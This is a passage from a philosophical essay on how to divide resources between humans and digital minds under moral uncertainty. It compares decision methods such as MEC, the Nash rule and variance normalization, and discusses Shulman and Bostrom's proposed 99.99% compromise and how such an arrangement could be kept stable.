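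| Credences below 0.1% ignored | 0 | 0.03% | 100% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0 | 0.1% | Over 99.99% |
| Theories known to be false excluded | 0 | 0.03% | 0, or 100% if she knows the theory is false |
| Desires, at a ratio of 5 | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, k = 5% | 0 | 0.03% | 100% |
| Highest median | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most believed theory first | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Humans get 90% in the satiable column because of the hard ceiling. Once digital minds have a tenth of the budget, giving them more adds no value on the capped theory, so even a tiny benefit to humans justifies giving humans the rest.

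## Whether stakes can be compared, and which doubts the methods cover

MEC and most of the limits on value need K to have a value. Some philosophers think it is meaningless to say that one theory has a thousand times as much at stake as another. If they are right, MEC gives no answer in the standard case, and digital minds cannot swamp human interests by having more at stake.

### The case against comparing

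Edward Gracely holds that values can never be compared across moral theories. Gustafsson and Torpman held the same view when they defended "my favourite theory". John Broome thinks such comparisons are almost always impossible.

Their main argument is that a theory's rankings don't show how its units of value compare with another theory's. On a single theory, the gap in value between A and B equals the gap between B and C if the theory ranks B equal to an even chance of A or C. If a theory ranks all such gambles consistently, its rankings determine its values except for the zero point and the size of the unit. The rankings given by the impartial and human-favouring theories are therefore consistent with both K = 1,000 and K = 1, yet at 10% credence MEC gives humans everything at one value and nothing at the other.

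Makins calls this the Scale Problem and distinguishes it from a deeper one, the Reference Problem. Two prioritarian views about healthcare may differ only in how much extra weight the worst-off patients get. They then share an account of what value is, and only a conversion rate is missing. The Reference Problem arises when choiceworthiness means different things in different theories. Comparing total utilitarianism with a theory based on special duties to one's own kind probably raises both problems.

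In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden imagines someone who can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. On the total view, the gain equals all the happiness that exists now. On the average view, the loss is half of the average person's current happiness. If she counts a unit of happiness the same on both views, she should go ahead unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden finds this conclusion crazy. Choosing another unit only moves the point at which the total view takes over, and neither theory specifies where that point belongs.

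Hedden adds that people can compare each other's pains partly because they share a biology. If two patients protest equally loudly during the same procedure and show similar neural activity, they are probably suffering about equally. He knows of nothing similar that could support comparisons between moral theories. Digital minds don't share human biology, so even within the impartial theory, comparing their welfare with that of humans is harder to justify than comparing welfare between humans.

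MacAskill and colleagues reply that a few hard cases can't show that all comparisons fail, and that some comparisons are easy. If Laura says she used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, we understand her even though her moral view has changed. A ranking of acts alone can't explain why a small chance that eating factory-farmed chicken is gravely wrong is a reason not to order it, so it isn't enough for a sceptic to say that Laura has only moved stealing further down her ranking.

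They also deny that swamping is evidence against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded that the planet's destruction was less bad than it sounded. This seems a good answer to Hedden's complaint about craziness. It doesn't answer the argument about units, because that would require a positive account of what makes a comparison true.

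### What a common scale could rest on

*Structural* accounts derive the scale from the pattern of each theory's own values. Equal range and equal variance become structural accounts if we treat them as descriptions of how theories actually compare, rather than as fallbacks for when theories aren't comparable. K then follows from arithmetic, so no discovery about digital minds could make it 1,000. Under equal range, K is always 1. Under equal variance with evenly spread options, it is 1 on the linear version of the human-favouring theory and about 1/87 on the satiable version.

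MacAskill and colleagues object to structural accounts with the example of Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests give him reasons to act, and finally that his own happiness matters. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. But on a structural account, his remaining values must count for more at each step to make up for the lost ones, until the last one disappears and everything is suddenly neutral.

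*Common-ground* accounts compare two theories through something both value equally. They work best where the human-favouring theory is total utilitarianism with digital minds left out. In that case K = r − 1, where r is the digital minds' efficiency advantage. With other theories, these accounts run into difficulties. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli once suggested matching theories wherever they agree about the relative sizes of two differences. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree, for instance, that saving Annie and Betty rather than Annie alone adds as much value as saving Annie rather than nobody. If each woman is 16 and would live 9 more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, saving one of them is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit then equals nine utilitarian ones. If the women are 64 instead, the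 prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones, which contradicts the first rate.

A mixed theory can sometimes supply the rate. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both matter, but knows how they would trade off if both did. He can use that rate to compare the theory on which only pleasure matters with the one on which only achievement does. Someone with a little credence in a view that combines impartial welfare with special ties to humans could get K in the same way. But if she thinks impartial welfare and special ties would be incomparable even within the combined view, as Abel's counterpart Beth thinks about pleasure and achievement, she has no K.

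MacAskill and colleagues favour a *universal scale*, on which choiceworthiness is like mass. Intuitively, a world in which everything was twice as massive would differ from ours, even though every ratio between masses would be the same, because an object's mass doesn't depend on other objects. If choiceworthiness works the same way, two theories can rank everything identically and still differ in how much everything matters, which makes one an *amplified* version of the other. K then has a true value for any two fully specified theories.

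On this account "the impartial theory" is a family of theories, and K depends heavily on which one the decision-maker has in mind. Suppose she believes that human and digital welfare both count, but that human welfare counts 10,000 times as much. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, the budget is worth 10,000 if it goes to humans and 1,000 if it goes to digital minds, so she favours humans. She also gives 10% credence to impartiality, which she could arrive at in two ways.

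| Version of impartiality | Budget in human hands | Budget in digital hands | K | Human share under MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans never had special worth | 1 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Digital minds share humans' special worth | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,110 | 0 |

The two versions agree about every division. According to MacAskill and colleagues, which one she should favour depends on why she was drawn to impartiality. If she likes its simplicity, she should lean towards the version that strips humans of special worth. If she thinks it is arbitrary whom she has special ties to, she should lean towards the version that extends those ties. Even if she strongly favours the first version, a credence of 0.1% in the second is enough for MEC to give digital minds everything.

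The universal scale assumes that moral properties exist independently of what anyone thinks, and that value behaves like mass. MacAskill and colleagues accept that someone with credence in other views about the nature of value may still find some theories incomparable. They offer only the ordinary methods of ethics for finding K: intuitions about cases, theoretical arguments and a reluctance to change one's beliefs more than necessary. These methods can rule out a theory on which a stranger's welfare matters a million times more than anyone supposed, but it is hard to see how they could settle whether K is 0.11 or 1,110.

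Ross has also suggested that K could be whatever value gives the right decision. If digital minds ought to get everything at 10% credence, then K is at least 9. MacAskill and colleagues think this reverses the explanation, since the stakes are supposed to be a reason for the decision. On Ross's suggestion, someone who was sure that humans should keep everything at that credence would know that K is at most 9 without learning anything about digital minds.

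Even a sceptic who thinks comparisons of stakes are meaningless may be unable to act without an exchange rate. In the draft paper *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) apply a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to a single decision. They conclude that any rational procedure chooses as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' values. The weights combine credence with K, so we can't infer either one from choices alone. For example, the same choices fit a K of 1 at 10% credence and a K of 11 at 1% credence.

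The Nash rule escapes this result by breaking a standard axiom of expected utility, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge. An expected-utility maximizer who finds two options equally good considers a coin toss between them just as good, but the Nash rule can prefer the toss to either option. Anyone who uses the rule to avoid comparing theories has to accept that preference.

### How the unit decides who gets swamped

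Doubt about K causes a problem even for people who accept a common scale. Suppose there are even odds that a digital mind gets 1,000 times as much welfare from a unit of resources as a human does, or a thousandth as much. The decision-maker is certain of the impartial theory and wants to know whether giving the unit to the digital mind or to the human is worth more on average.

| Held constant at 1 | Value of the other if digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient | Value of the other if they are a thousandth as efficient | Average |
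|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare per unit of resources | Digital: 1,000 | Digital: 0.001 | Digital: about 500 |
| Digital welfare per unit of resources | Human: 0.001 | Human: 1,000 | Human: about 500 |

Measured in human units, digital minds are about 500 times as valuable as humans in expectation, so she should give them everything. With the same odds and possible ratios measured in digital units, humans are about 500 times as valuable, so she should give everything to humans instead.

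Philosophers call this the *two envelopes problem*, after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another. If yours holds some amount A, the other holds 2A or A/2, which averages 1.25A, so it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is that A stands for the smaller sum in one case and the larger sum in the other.

The same thing can happen between theories. Suppose that K is equally likely to be 1,000 or a thousandth. If the decision-maker fixes the human-favouring theory's unit, K averages about 500, and at 10% credence in the impartial theory, digital minds get everything. If she fixes the impartial theory's unit, the human-favouring theory has about 500 times as much at stake on average, and humans get everything. Choosing a unit therefore amounts to claiming that one possibility has much higher stakes than the other.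 In human units, the stakes are high if digital minds are efficient and very low if they aren't, while in digital units the reverse is true.

### Human experience as the unit

One proposed solution is to hold the value of human experience constant. We understand welfare through our own pleasures and pains, and we use theories about other beings to estimate how much of the same thing they have. When scientists revised their estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain from 100 billion to about 86 billion, people's headaches did not become less important. Similarly, someone who learned that ice is water would conclude that the world contains more water than she had thought, but her view of the water in her glass would not change. On this account, discovering that digital minds feel intensely would raise our estimate of the total welfare in the world without changing the value of human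 experience.

A more technical reason is that a digital mind might feel nothing, so its welfare can't serve as the unit. If its welfare were zero, a human would be worth infinitely many digital minds, and even a small chance of this would make the average infinite. Human welfare avoids this problem because we know it isn't zero.

Fixing the human unit favours digital minds in the example by about 500 to 1. It will often favour them, because a being that feels nothing counts for zero and there is no obvious limit to how much an efficient one could count for. Small chances of very high efficiency therefore raise the average.

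Human experience may not provide a single unit, though. People are unsure how a pleasure compares with the fulfilment of a strong wish. If there are even odds that fulfilling the wish matters twice as much or half as much as the pleasure, then whichever one we hold constant, the other is worth 1.25 times as much on average. The choice could matter a lot for digital minds that had strong wishes and no pleasures. One fix is to do the calculation separately with each human unit and combine the results by a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral parliament.

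Digital minds could also use the argument. A digital official who understood welfare through its own experience would hold the digital unit fixed, and in the example it would conclude that humans are 500 times as valuable. The human and digital officials would then each want to give everything to the other's side. Defenders of the human unit can answer that people with different starting points often disagree about morality. That answer seems less comfortable when both officials accept the same moral theory and evidence, and differ only in which of them is human.

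The human unit also fits factual uncertainty better than moral uncertainty. It assumes that human welfare has the same value whichever hypothesis is true. That is reasonable when the hypotheses concern what a machine feels, but much less so when one of them is that humans never had special worth. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who thinks human welfare is worth ten times as much as animal welfare because humans are rational, and then comes to think the two are equal. He may have decided that animals are rational in the way that matters, or that rationality never added any value. A rule that always held the value of human welfare constant would rule out the second change of mind.

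### Gambles inside a single theory

Variance normalization, bargaining and moral parliaments limit the influence of any one moral theory, but not of any one hypothesis about the facts. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, no delegate represents a factual hypothesis. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt average over factual hypotheses within each theory before bargaining starts.

They illustrate the difference with two equally probable theories and a fact that is equally likely to go either way. The first option is a gamble worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, depending on the fact, so its expected value is 1.5 on each theory. The second option is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second, whatever the fact turns out to be. MEC ranks the options equally. If disagreement is worth 0 on both theories, the Nash rule picks the gamble, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25 and 2 × 1 is 2. The Nash rule therefore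 avoids moral risk but is indifferent to factual risk.

A decision-maker might be certain of the impartial theory but think there is only a 1% chance that digital minds are conscious. If they are conscious, K is 1,000, so giving them the budget produces 1,001 units of welfare and giving it to humans produces 1. The expected welfare is 0.01 × 1,001, or about 10, if digital minds get everything, and 1 if humans do. She therefore gives digital minds everything, although she is 99% sure that this will benefit no one.

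When only one moral theory is considered, none of the three methods stops digital minds from getting everything once the chance that they are conscious passes one in 1,001. Rescaling a single theory leaves its ranking unchanged, bargaining has no second party, and every delegate in a parliament votes the same way. A 1% chance is well above one in 1,001, and it is low compared with the median estimates in Caviola and Saad's survey.

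Some of the limits on value do help, because they also apply to factual risk. With Buchak's weighting and r(p) = p², the 1% chance of consciousness gets a weight of 0.0001, so the digital option is worth about 0.1 and humans keep everything. Humans would lose everything if that chance rose above about 3.2%.

A rival theory restores the protection but makes the result insensitive to evidence about whether digital minds are conscious. In the linear standard case, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash rule gives digital minds a tenth of the budget whether the chance that they are conscious is 1% or 100%. If that chance falls just below one in 1,001, the impartial theory also prefers humans, and digital minds get nothing.

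Variance normalization has an odder problem, which Christian Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues. In a version adapted to digital minds, a decision-maker has 4/9 credence in a human-favouring theory, 2/9 credence that an impartial theory is true and digital minds feel nothing, and 3/9 credence that the impartial theory is true and digital minds are conscious. Humans should get everything on the first two hypotheses and nothing on the third, and the stakes are the same on all three. Averaged over the facts, the impartial theory slightly favours giving the resources to digital minds. Variance normalization scales up this slight preference to match the human-favouring theory's. The impartial theory's 5/9 credence then outweighs the human-favouring theory's 4/9, so digital minds get everything, even though the decision-maker has 6/9 credence that humans should.

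She then rules out the combination of the impartial theory with unfeeling digital minds. Her credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and humans now get everything because she ruled out a hypothesis that favoured them. MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively respond by averaging over moral and factual possibilities together, on scales fixed in advance. Under this approach, humans get everything both before and after she rules out the combination. The approach makes no difference for the impartial decision-maker with the 1% gamble, because she has only one theory.

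### Is doubt about sentience moral or factual?

The kind of doubt behind the 1% now matters a great deal. If the question of whether digital minds are conscious is factual, the decision-maker has one theory. If her doubt is about which systems morality should count, she has two theories, one with 1% credence that includes digital minds and one with 99% credence that leaves them out. The human share on linear theories is as follows.

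| Method | Doubt is factual | Doubt is moral |
|---|---|---|
| MEC, with human welfare as the unit | 0 | 0 |
| My favourite theory | 0 | 100% |
| Equal variance | 0 | 100% |
| Nash rule, from the worst outcomes | 0 | 99% |
| Shares proportional to credence | 0 | 99% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of fanaticism is a case of this kind. Heiyau rejects discrimination between species but is almost sure that insects are not sentient. When she reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, she decides to devote almost all her time, money and energy to relieving their suffering, because their numbers outweigh her doubt. In the draft, insects outnumber humans by 11 or 12 orders of magnitude, but 10¹⁹ is only about a billion insects per person, or nine orders of magnitude. With either figure, a tiny credence that insects are sentient is enough for their interests to outweigh those of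 humans, if an insect's suffering counts as much as a human's.

In analysing such cases, they treat concern for insects as a rival moral theory with a credence of, say, 1%, opposed by a more common-sense theory. If bargaining starts from the worst outcomes, the Nash rule would then commit about 1% of Heiyau's efforts to insects, or give insects a 1% chance of getting all of them. But as they describe Heiyau, she doubts that insects are sentient, not that sentient insects would matter. If that doubt is factual, their model averages over it within her single moral theory, and the Nash rule recommends what they call arguably inappropriate.

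Scientists can't settle her doubt by measurement. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* explains that nobody can directly measure an insect's inner experience, so researchers infer what they can from behaviour and cognitive abilities. Wild Animal Initiative's *Handling uncertainty about moral patienthood* argues that nobody can be certain of any being's sentience but their own, and that doubt about sentience brings doubt about whether a being matters morally. Neither point makes the doubt a moral one, because a question can have a factual answer that no instrument will ever reveal.

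A better test is to imagine that Heiyau knew everything about how insects are built and behave. If her doubt would disappear, it is factual. If it would remain, whether it is factual or moral depends on what consciousness is. If consciousness is a real feature that a creature either has or lacks, beyond anything an observer could record, her doubt is still factual. But perhaps "conscious" has no sharp boundary in nature, and asking whether an insect is conscious is like asking whether a virus is alive. In that case, once she knows how insects work, she has nothing left to find out, and the remaining question of which creatures to care about is a moral one.

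The test matters more for digital minds because engineers can already record every step a program takes. Much of the remaining doubt about whether a program is conscious would therefore survive full knowledge of how it works, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of that kind have factual answers.

The doubt can also be partly factual and partly moral. Suppose the decision-maker is 1% confident that digital minds count because she sees a 10% chance that a system has a certain architecture and has 10% credence that anything with that architecture deserves moral concern. She then has 10% credence in a theory on which the digital option has an expected value of about 100, given the uncertainty about the architecture, and 90% credence in a theory on which it is worth nothing. The Nash rule gives humans 90% of the resources. With the same 1% confidence, it gave them 99% when the doubt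 was entirely moral and nothing when it was entirely factual.

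## How much human-favouring views need

How bad an unequal division is for humans depends on how much of the total they can use. In the satiable version of the human-favouring theory, a tiny share secures most of what humans could ever get. This version follows Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

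### The 99.99% compromise

Under total utilitarianism, policy C is about 99.99% as good as B, because value is proportional to the resources that go to the most efficient minds. From an ordinary human perspective, Shulman and Bostrom think C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, because an economy of digital minds could produce many orders of magnitude more wealth than today's, and a ten-thousandth of it might still be a fortune. Under C, humans would together be a hundred times as rich as they are now if total wealth grew a millionfold, but poorer if it grew less than ten-thousandfold.

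Shulman and Bostrom give four reasons for making C likelier at the expense of A and B. Doing so hedges against moral error and reflects the diversity of people's values. It also makes strategic sense for rivals who would each prefer a sure compromise to a gamble on taking everything. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) had already argued this about groups with different values that compete for power. The last reason is realpolitik, since C may be the deal that the parties can get. Shulman and Bostrom would add safeguards against creating minds that suffer intensely, even if humans lose something as a result, because humanity can thrive without such minds.

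The 90% estimate has much less support than the 99.99% one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers's commentary for Arb Research, points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why a huge total would make the other 99.99% nearly worthless to humans. Mathers guesses that they have diminishing returns in mind. But Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* suggested that advanced technology might give humans new, resource-hungry ways to reach very high wellbeing. Both claims are tentative, so they don't contradict each other outright. If the earlier one is right, though, the value to humans of 0.01% of resources could fall far short of the 90% estimate.

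### What the 90% assumes

The estimate is a claim about how quickly value levels off, under the human-favouring theory, as the human share of resources grows. The table compares the value of humans having 0.01% of resources with the value of their having everything, for different rates of levelling off.

| How value rises with human resources | Value of 0.01%, compared with everything |
|---|---|
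| In proportion (the linear version) | 0.01% |
| With the square root of resources | 1% |
| Equally for each tenfold increase, if the total is a million times subsistence | 33% |
| Equally for each tenfold increase, if the total is 10³⁵ times subsistence | 89% |
| Levels off, with half the value at 1/90,000 of the total (the satiable version) | 90% |
| Only if humans hold at least half of everything | 0 |

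Diminishing returns alone are not enough. If value rises with the square root of resources, a person needs four times the wealth to be twice as well off, but C is still worth only 1% of A, no matter how large the total is.

If every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same, C costs humans four such steps. When the total is a million times what humans need to subsist, A puts them six steps above subsistence and C puts them two. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 90% would require A to be forty steps up, so that losing four removes only a tenth of the value. *No Easy Eutopia*, by the AI research group Forethought, estimates that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If everyone alive today shared the starlight from those galaxies, each person would have very roughly 10³⁵ times the power that a human body uses, which is about 35 steps. The 90% estimate is therefore about right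 if the whole reachable universe is at stake, but badly wrong if only the solar system's near future is.

The choice between the satiable and linear versions affects humans more than the choice of method does. In the standard case with K = 1,000, the main methods give humans anywhere from 0.01% to 100% of resources on the satiable version, but every share secures at least 90% of the possible human value. On the linear version, the same methods leave humans with anything from nothing to everything. MEC is an exception at extreme stakes, since it gives humans nothing on either version once K reaches 810,000. The method still matters greatly for digital minds, whose share on the satiable version can be nearly everything, a tenth or nothing.

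The satiable version also has a defect, because it sets the halfway point at a share of the total, when people are more plausibly satisfied by an absolute amount. If the total were 20 billion galaxies, humans would need about 220,000 of them to get half the value they could have, which is a strange requirement for a theory about human comfort.

### Wants that wealth satisfies and wants that it does not

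Health, comfort and security are the human interests that a small share of resources could most plausibly meet. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect that advanced AI could give humans perfect health, extreme longevity and great happiness. They suggest three minimums, with a plausible but progressively weaker case for each: everyone should have at least a fantastically good life, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10%.

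A quadrillionth of the total for each of 8 billion people adds up to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of what C provides. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is still about two million stars per person. The 10% level is a thousand times what C provides. Humans don't need 10% of the universe to live well, so the case for it has to rest on something else, such as a fair claim to a say in the future.

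Land is different, because no amount of distant wealth makes more of the Earth. Galaxies cannot compensate someone who values a particular coastline or holy city. But this interest is easy to respect, since such places make up almost none of the total resources and impartial theories give them no special value. So if humans get 0.01% of resources, it matters which 0.01% they get.

Views that value rank are harder to accommodate. Shulman and Bostrom note that pleasure from relative status or power over others is "structurally scarce", because one person's gain in rank is another's loss. Human predominance is scarce in the same way. Suppose that, on a human-favouring theory, all value depends on humans holding at least half of all resources. At 10% credence in the impartial theory, MEC gives humans exactly half if K is below 18, and nothing if K is above 18. The Nash rule, starting from the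 worst outcomes, gives them half for any K. Under C, humans lose everything that has value on this theory, although they may be very rich.

Political control is similar, because a group with 0.01% of the votes has practically no control. Shulman and Bostrom accept that under ordinary democratic principles a huge digital majority would decide on taxes, transfers and property rights. Humans could keep control of their own territory, which would satisfy someone who wants self-government but not someone who wants humans to govern everything.

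For some wants, twice the resources are worth twice as much. A person who wants as many human descendants as possible, for example, can always use more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds self-interested examples. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want more blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Technology could also create such wants. Bostrom and Shulman count uploading (running a human mind on a computer) among the benefits humans might enjoy. An uploaded human, like a digital mind, could keep using extra hardware to gain extra years of experience, and would no longer be easy to satisfy.

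Even a weak want of this kind undermines the 90% estimate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* models people who get diminishing value from basics, such as food and shelter, and constant value from "self-sims", simulations of themselves or of people living in their own culture. With the essay's numbers, each person spends $400 on basics and almost everything after that on self-sims, unless people can agree to fund something they all value. If A gave each of them a trillion dollars, C would give each a hundred million. That would pay for all their basics, but C would be worth only 0.01% as much to them as A, the same as on the linear version. Growth therefore supports the estimate only for people whose wants all level off.

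Billionaires' giving is weak evidence about what very rich people do with their money. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return this would earn them $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. We might expect people who had run out of things to want for themselves to give more. But Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures* notes that billionaires probably reinvest most of that income, and some may give it away later.

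However, what people want doesn't determine what a moral theory should protect. A human-favouring theory can give priority to human needs without treating a wish to own more galaxies than one's neighbour as a moral claim. Someone who favours humans because they don't want people to be poor, frightened or displaced can accept C if the total is large enough, but someone who wants the future to belong mainly to humans can't accept it at any total.

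### Impartial views with a limit

If an impartial theory could be satisfied too, the conflict would almost disappear. Suppose both theories have the satiable shape, and each reaches half its possible value with 1/90,000 of the resources. At K = 1,000, humans then get 8.7% of the resources under MEC instead of 0.03%. Even at K = 1 million, where they got nothing before, they get 0.3%, which is enough for 99.6% of the possible value on the human-favouring theory.

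Forethought argues that impartial views of this kind are rare. An impartial view might cap the total value of the universe, but the universe is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations. Humanity would then add only a tiny part of the total, and even a value curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small range. The view would therefore behave like a linear one in practice.

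A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Such a view can rank one option above another even though it offers a lower chance of reaching each level of goodness. It also needs a rule for combining good and bad. If good and bad are totalled separately, each with its own limit, the result is very sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose one flourishing star system gets halfway to the ceiling on good. If bad things count equally, one star system's worth of misery gets halfway to the limit on bad and cancels half of everything achievable, even in a civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy.

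If bad is subtracted from good before the limit applies, the view is easier to satisfy but has a different flaw. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness would cancel out, and adding one pleasant star system would then turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one. Forethought finds this implausible. Its argument is persuasive against treating satiable impartial views as the normal case, but a decision-maker could still give them some credence. Under MEC, that credence would not help humans much, because the unlimited version would still favour giving more resources to digital minds.

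### When trade works

The same difference in shape lets people with different moral views trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought imagines that most people have common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get close to the best future it can imagine. The Milky Way is one galaxy in 20 billion, while C would give humans two million.

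Differing preferences about location, timing and risk also make it easier to divide resources. Some people care more about our own solar system, or about benefits that arrive while they are alive, and some would rather not rely on a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy. Bostrom and Shulman note that total views are indifferent to where and when good things happen, so whatever influence those views get could mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future. Forethought applies the idea to digital welfare. If most people care little about digital minds, but improving those minds' lives is cheap, the minority who do care could pay for it.

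Trade achieves much less if both views are linear. Each favours using as many resources as possible for its own purpose, and neither side can offer something that it values little but the other values a lot. The exception is a *hybrid good* that serves both purposes, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. Forethought calculates that between two linear views with equal resources, even a nearly perfect hybrid only doubles what each side gets. Uploaded humans might be a hybrid in the dispute considered here, if they used resources as efficiently as other digital minds and the human-favouring theory still counted them as human. But Forethought expects the best use of resources on each linear view to usually be very specific, which makes a good hybrid unlikely.

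*Moral public goods* proposes a different kind of deal for people with linear wants. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values their own self-sims a thousand times as much as "consensium", meaning whatever everyone values, and cares nothing for other people's self-sims. Without a deal, they all make self-sims. If they all agree to make consensium instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off.

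This needs coordination, because each person does best if everyone else pays for consensium while they go on making self-sims. Forethought thinks taxation is the most proven solution and finds voluntary contracts surprisingly hard to design. The deal also doesn't help if people devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared causes regardless of cost, as many seem to do now. It could also be bad for digital minds, because if only humans take part, what they all value may be societies of happy humans, even if other minds could get more joy from the same resources.

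Timing also affects what people will accept. People whose wants are partly satiable can get most of what they want from an early bargain that covers their basics. If they bargain when they are already rich, only their linear wants remain, and satisfying those takes a lot of resources. Similarly, in the earlier result, settling the budget in a hundred slices raised the human share from 1% to 88%. In both cases, the human side asks for more because it has already secured what mattered most to it.

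Threats could destroy the gains altogether. Someone could threaten to mistreat animals or digital minds unless people who care about them hand over resources. *Better Futures* gives the example of a future in which 1% of all resources go into carrying out such threats. If good and bad weigh equally, this lowers the future's value by at most two percentage points, but if bad weighs a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. C's 99.99% score likewise assumes that humans do no great harm with their share. If they used it to run miserable digital minds, and suffering weighed ten thousand times as much as happiness, the suffering would cancel out all the good in the rest. Shulman and Bostrom's safeguards against misery therefore matter much more to the compromise than the 0.01% suggests.

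### Keeping the compromise

An agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would not keep C for long if she were free to revise it. With 10% credence in the impartial theory, she chooses a human share of exactly 0.01% when K is 8,100. What she does after that depends on why K changes. Suppose humans reach half their possible value with an amount a of resources, the total is W, and each unit is worth k in digital hands. Then s is a/W and K is kW, and the MEC formula gives humans an amount

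xW = 3√(a/k) − a

The amount humans keep does not depend on total resources, so their share shrinks as the economy grows. As digital minds become more efficient, k rises and the amount falls, reaching zero when k = 9/a.

| Change after the agreement | Human share MEC now recommends | Human value secured |
|---|---|---|
| None (K = 8,100) | 0.01% | 90% |
| Total resources grow tenfold | 0.001% | 90% |
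| Digital minds become ten times as efficient | 0.0024% | 68% |
| Digital minds become a hundred times as efficient | 0 | 0 |

New digital minds can have a similar effect even if they are no more efficient than the old ones. On a person-affecting view that counts only existing beings, they gain a claim to resources as soon as they exist. If this raised the weight of the case for digital minds from 10% to 50%, the recommended human share at K = 8,100 would fall from 0.01% to 0.0026%, and humans would then secure 70% of the possible value.

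Shulman and Bostrom's four reasons don't all support keeping the agreement equally well once it is made. Hedging against moral error supports whatever division looks best at the time, so it gives an agent no reason to keep an earlier one. The strategic and political reasons depend on humans having something to offer or withhold, and they weaken as digital minds come to outnumber and outthink humans. Respect for people's different values doesn't depend on K or on power, but it doesn't determine a specific division.

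Bostrom and Shulman recognise that the hard part is keeping the arrangement. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and will design their successors to want the same. Their later paper adds that if wars and expropriations happened at historical rates but on digital timescales, a human would be very unlikely to live out a normal lifespan in peace. They therefore want extremely stable protections, and suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement permanently.

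Two parties could build such a bot together, but the more sophisticated one might hide a flaw in it. It would be safer for the weaker party to design the bot and the stronger to inspect it, provided the weaker party could design a capable enough one. Humans would probably be the weaker party, which is a reason to settle the terms before the gap becomes too wide.

Rapid copying is another threat, since claims on a shared fund could grow without limit. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs or by issuing permits. If people could duplicate themselves, a person might have to share one vote with all the copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules we would accept for humans with these powers may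 be acceptable for digital minds too. (Whether favouring humans is unjust discrimination is a question for the next section.)

If all the copies also claimed an equal basic income, it could fall below what humans need to live on. But Mathers doubts that non-discrimination requires a state to pay everyone the same. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that other citizens don't get, and few people find this unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they need more to survive. This is a good reply to the worry about equal payments, but it justifies only what humans need and doesn't limit the number of claimants. It therefore supports a guaranteed minimum much better than it supports 0.01% of everything.

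Human property rights may not settle the matter either. Shulman and Bostrom say that deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and rights as well as by results, do not require people to give everything to whoever would benefit most. Mathers warns that some of these theories may be as demanding as utilitarianism, but guesses that they would not require this transfer, because super-beneficiaries are unlikely to face death or serious suffering without it. Shulman and Bostrom's account of digital life makes that guess doubtful. They describe owners deleting minds that could have lived long and replacing them as soon as a newer version is more profitable. A mind about to die young would have a strong claim to the resources that could save it, even under theories that usually let people keep their property.

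The most controversial part of Shulman and Bostrom's answer is designing new minds to support human privileges. They compare the cost of these privileges to what societies already spend on the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family, and they think the case for them is stronger if the digital minds approve. Critics of genetic engineering such as Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel object to parents controlling a child's inclinations in detail, and the same objection could apply here. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. They add that a light preference for respecting humans need not cause the inner conflict one might fear in an engineered child.

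The reply explains why choosing a mind's preferences may be permissible, but not why its consent should count in favour of the arrangement. If designers can produce approval for any division, approval cannot show that this division is fair. In the later paper, Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs when someone has engineered that consent.

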